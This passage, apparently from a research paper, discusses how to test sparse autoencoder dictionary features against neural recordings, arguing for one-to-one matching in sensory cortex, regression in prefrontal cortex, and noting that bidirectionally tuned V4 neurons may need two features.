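These results suggest testing dictionary features differently in different cortical areas. One-to-one matching is reasonable in sensory cortex, where some features of a good dictionary should resemble individual neurons. In prefrontal cortex, where many neurons mix variables, even a correct dictionary could score poorly on one-to-one matching, and a regression on a few features would be fairer. A rotation fitted to the neurons on training data would be a useful upper benchmark. If a dictionary scored nearly as well as this rotation without having learned from the neurons, that would be strong evidence for its directions.

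Even in visual cortex, describing one neuron's responses may take two features. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) describes V4 neurons that respond in a graded, roughly linear way along an axis from their least to their most activating images. A sparse autoencoder's feature activations can't be negative, so it might represent the two ends of such an axis as separate features. If a neuron's rate rises with one feature and falls equally with another, and the two are unrelated and equally variable, the best single feature correlates with the rate at only 0.71. A regression that can give the two features opposite signs predicts the rate perfectly. The study leaves open whether the axes of V4 neurons can be broken down into a small set of shared components, as a successful dictionary would do.
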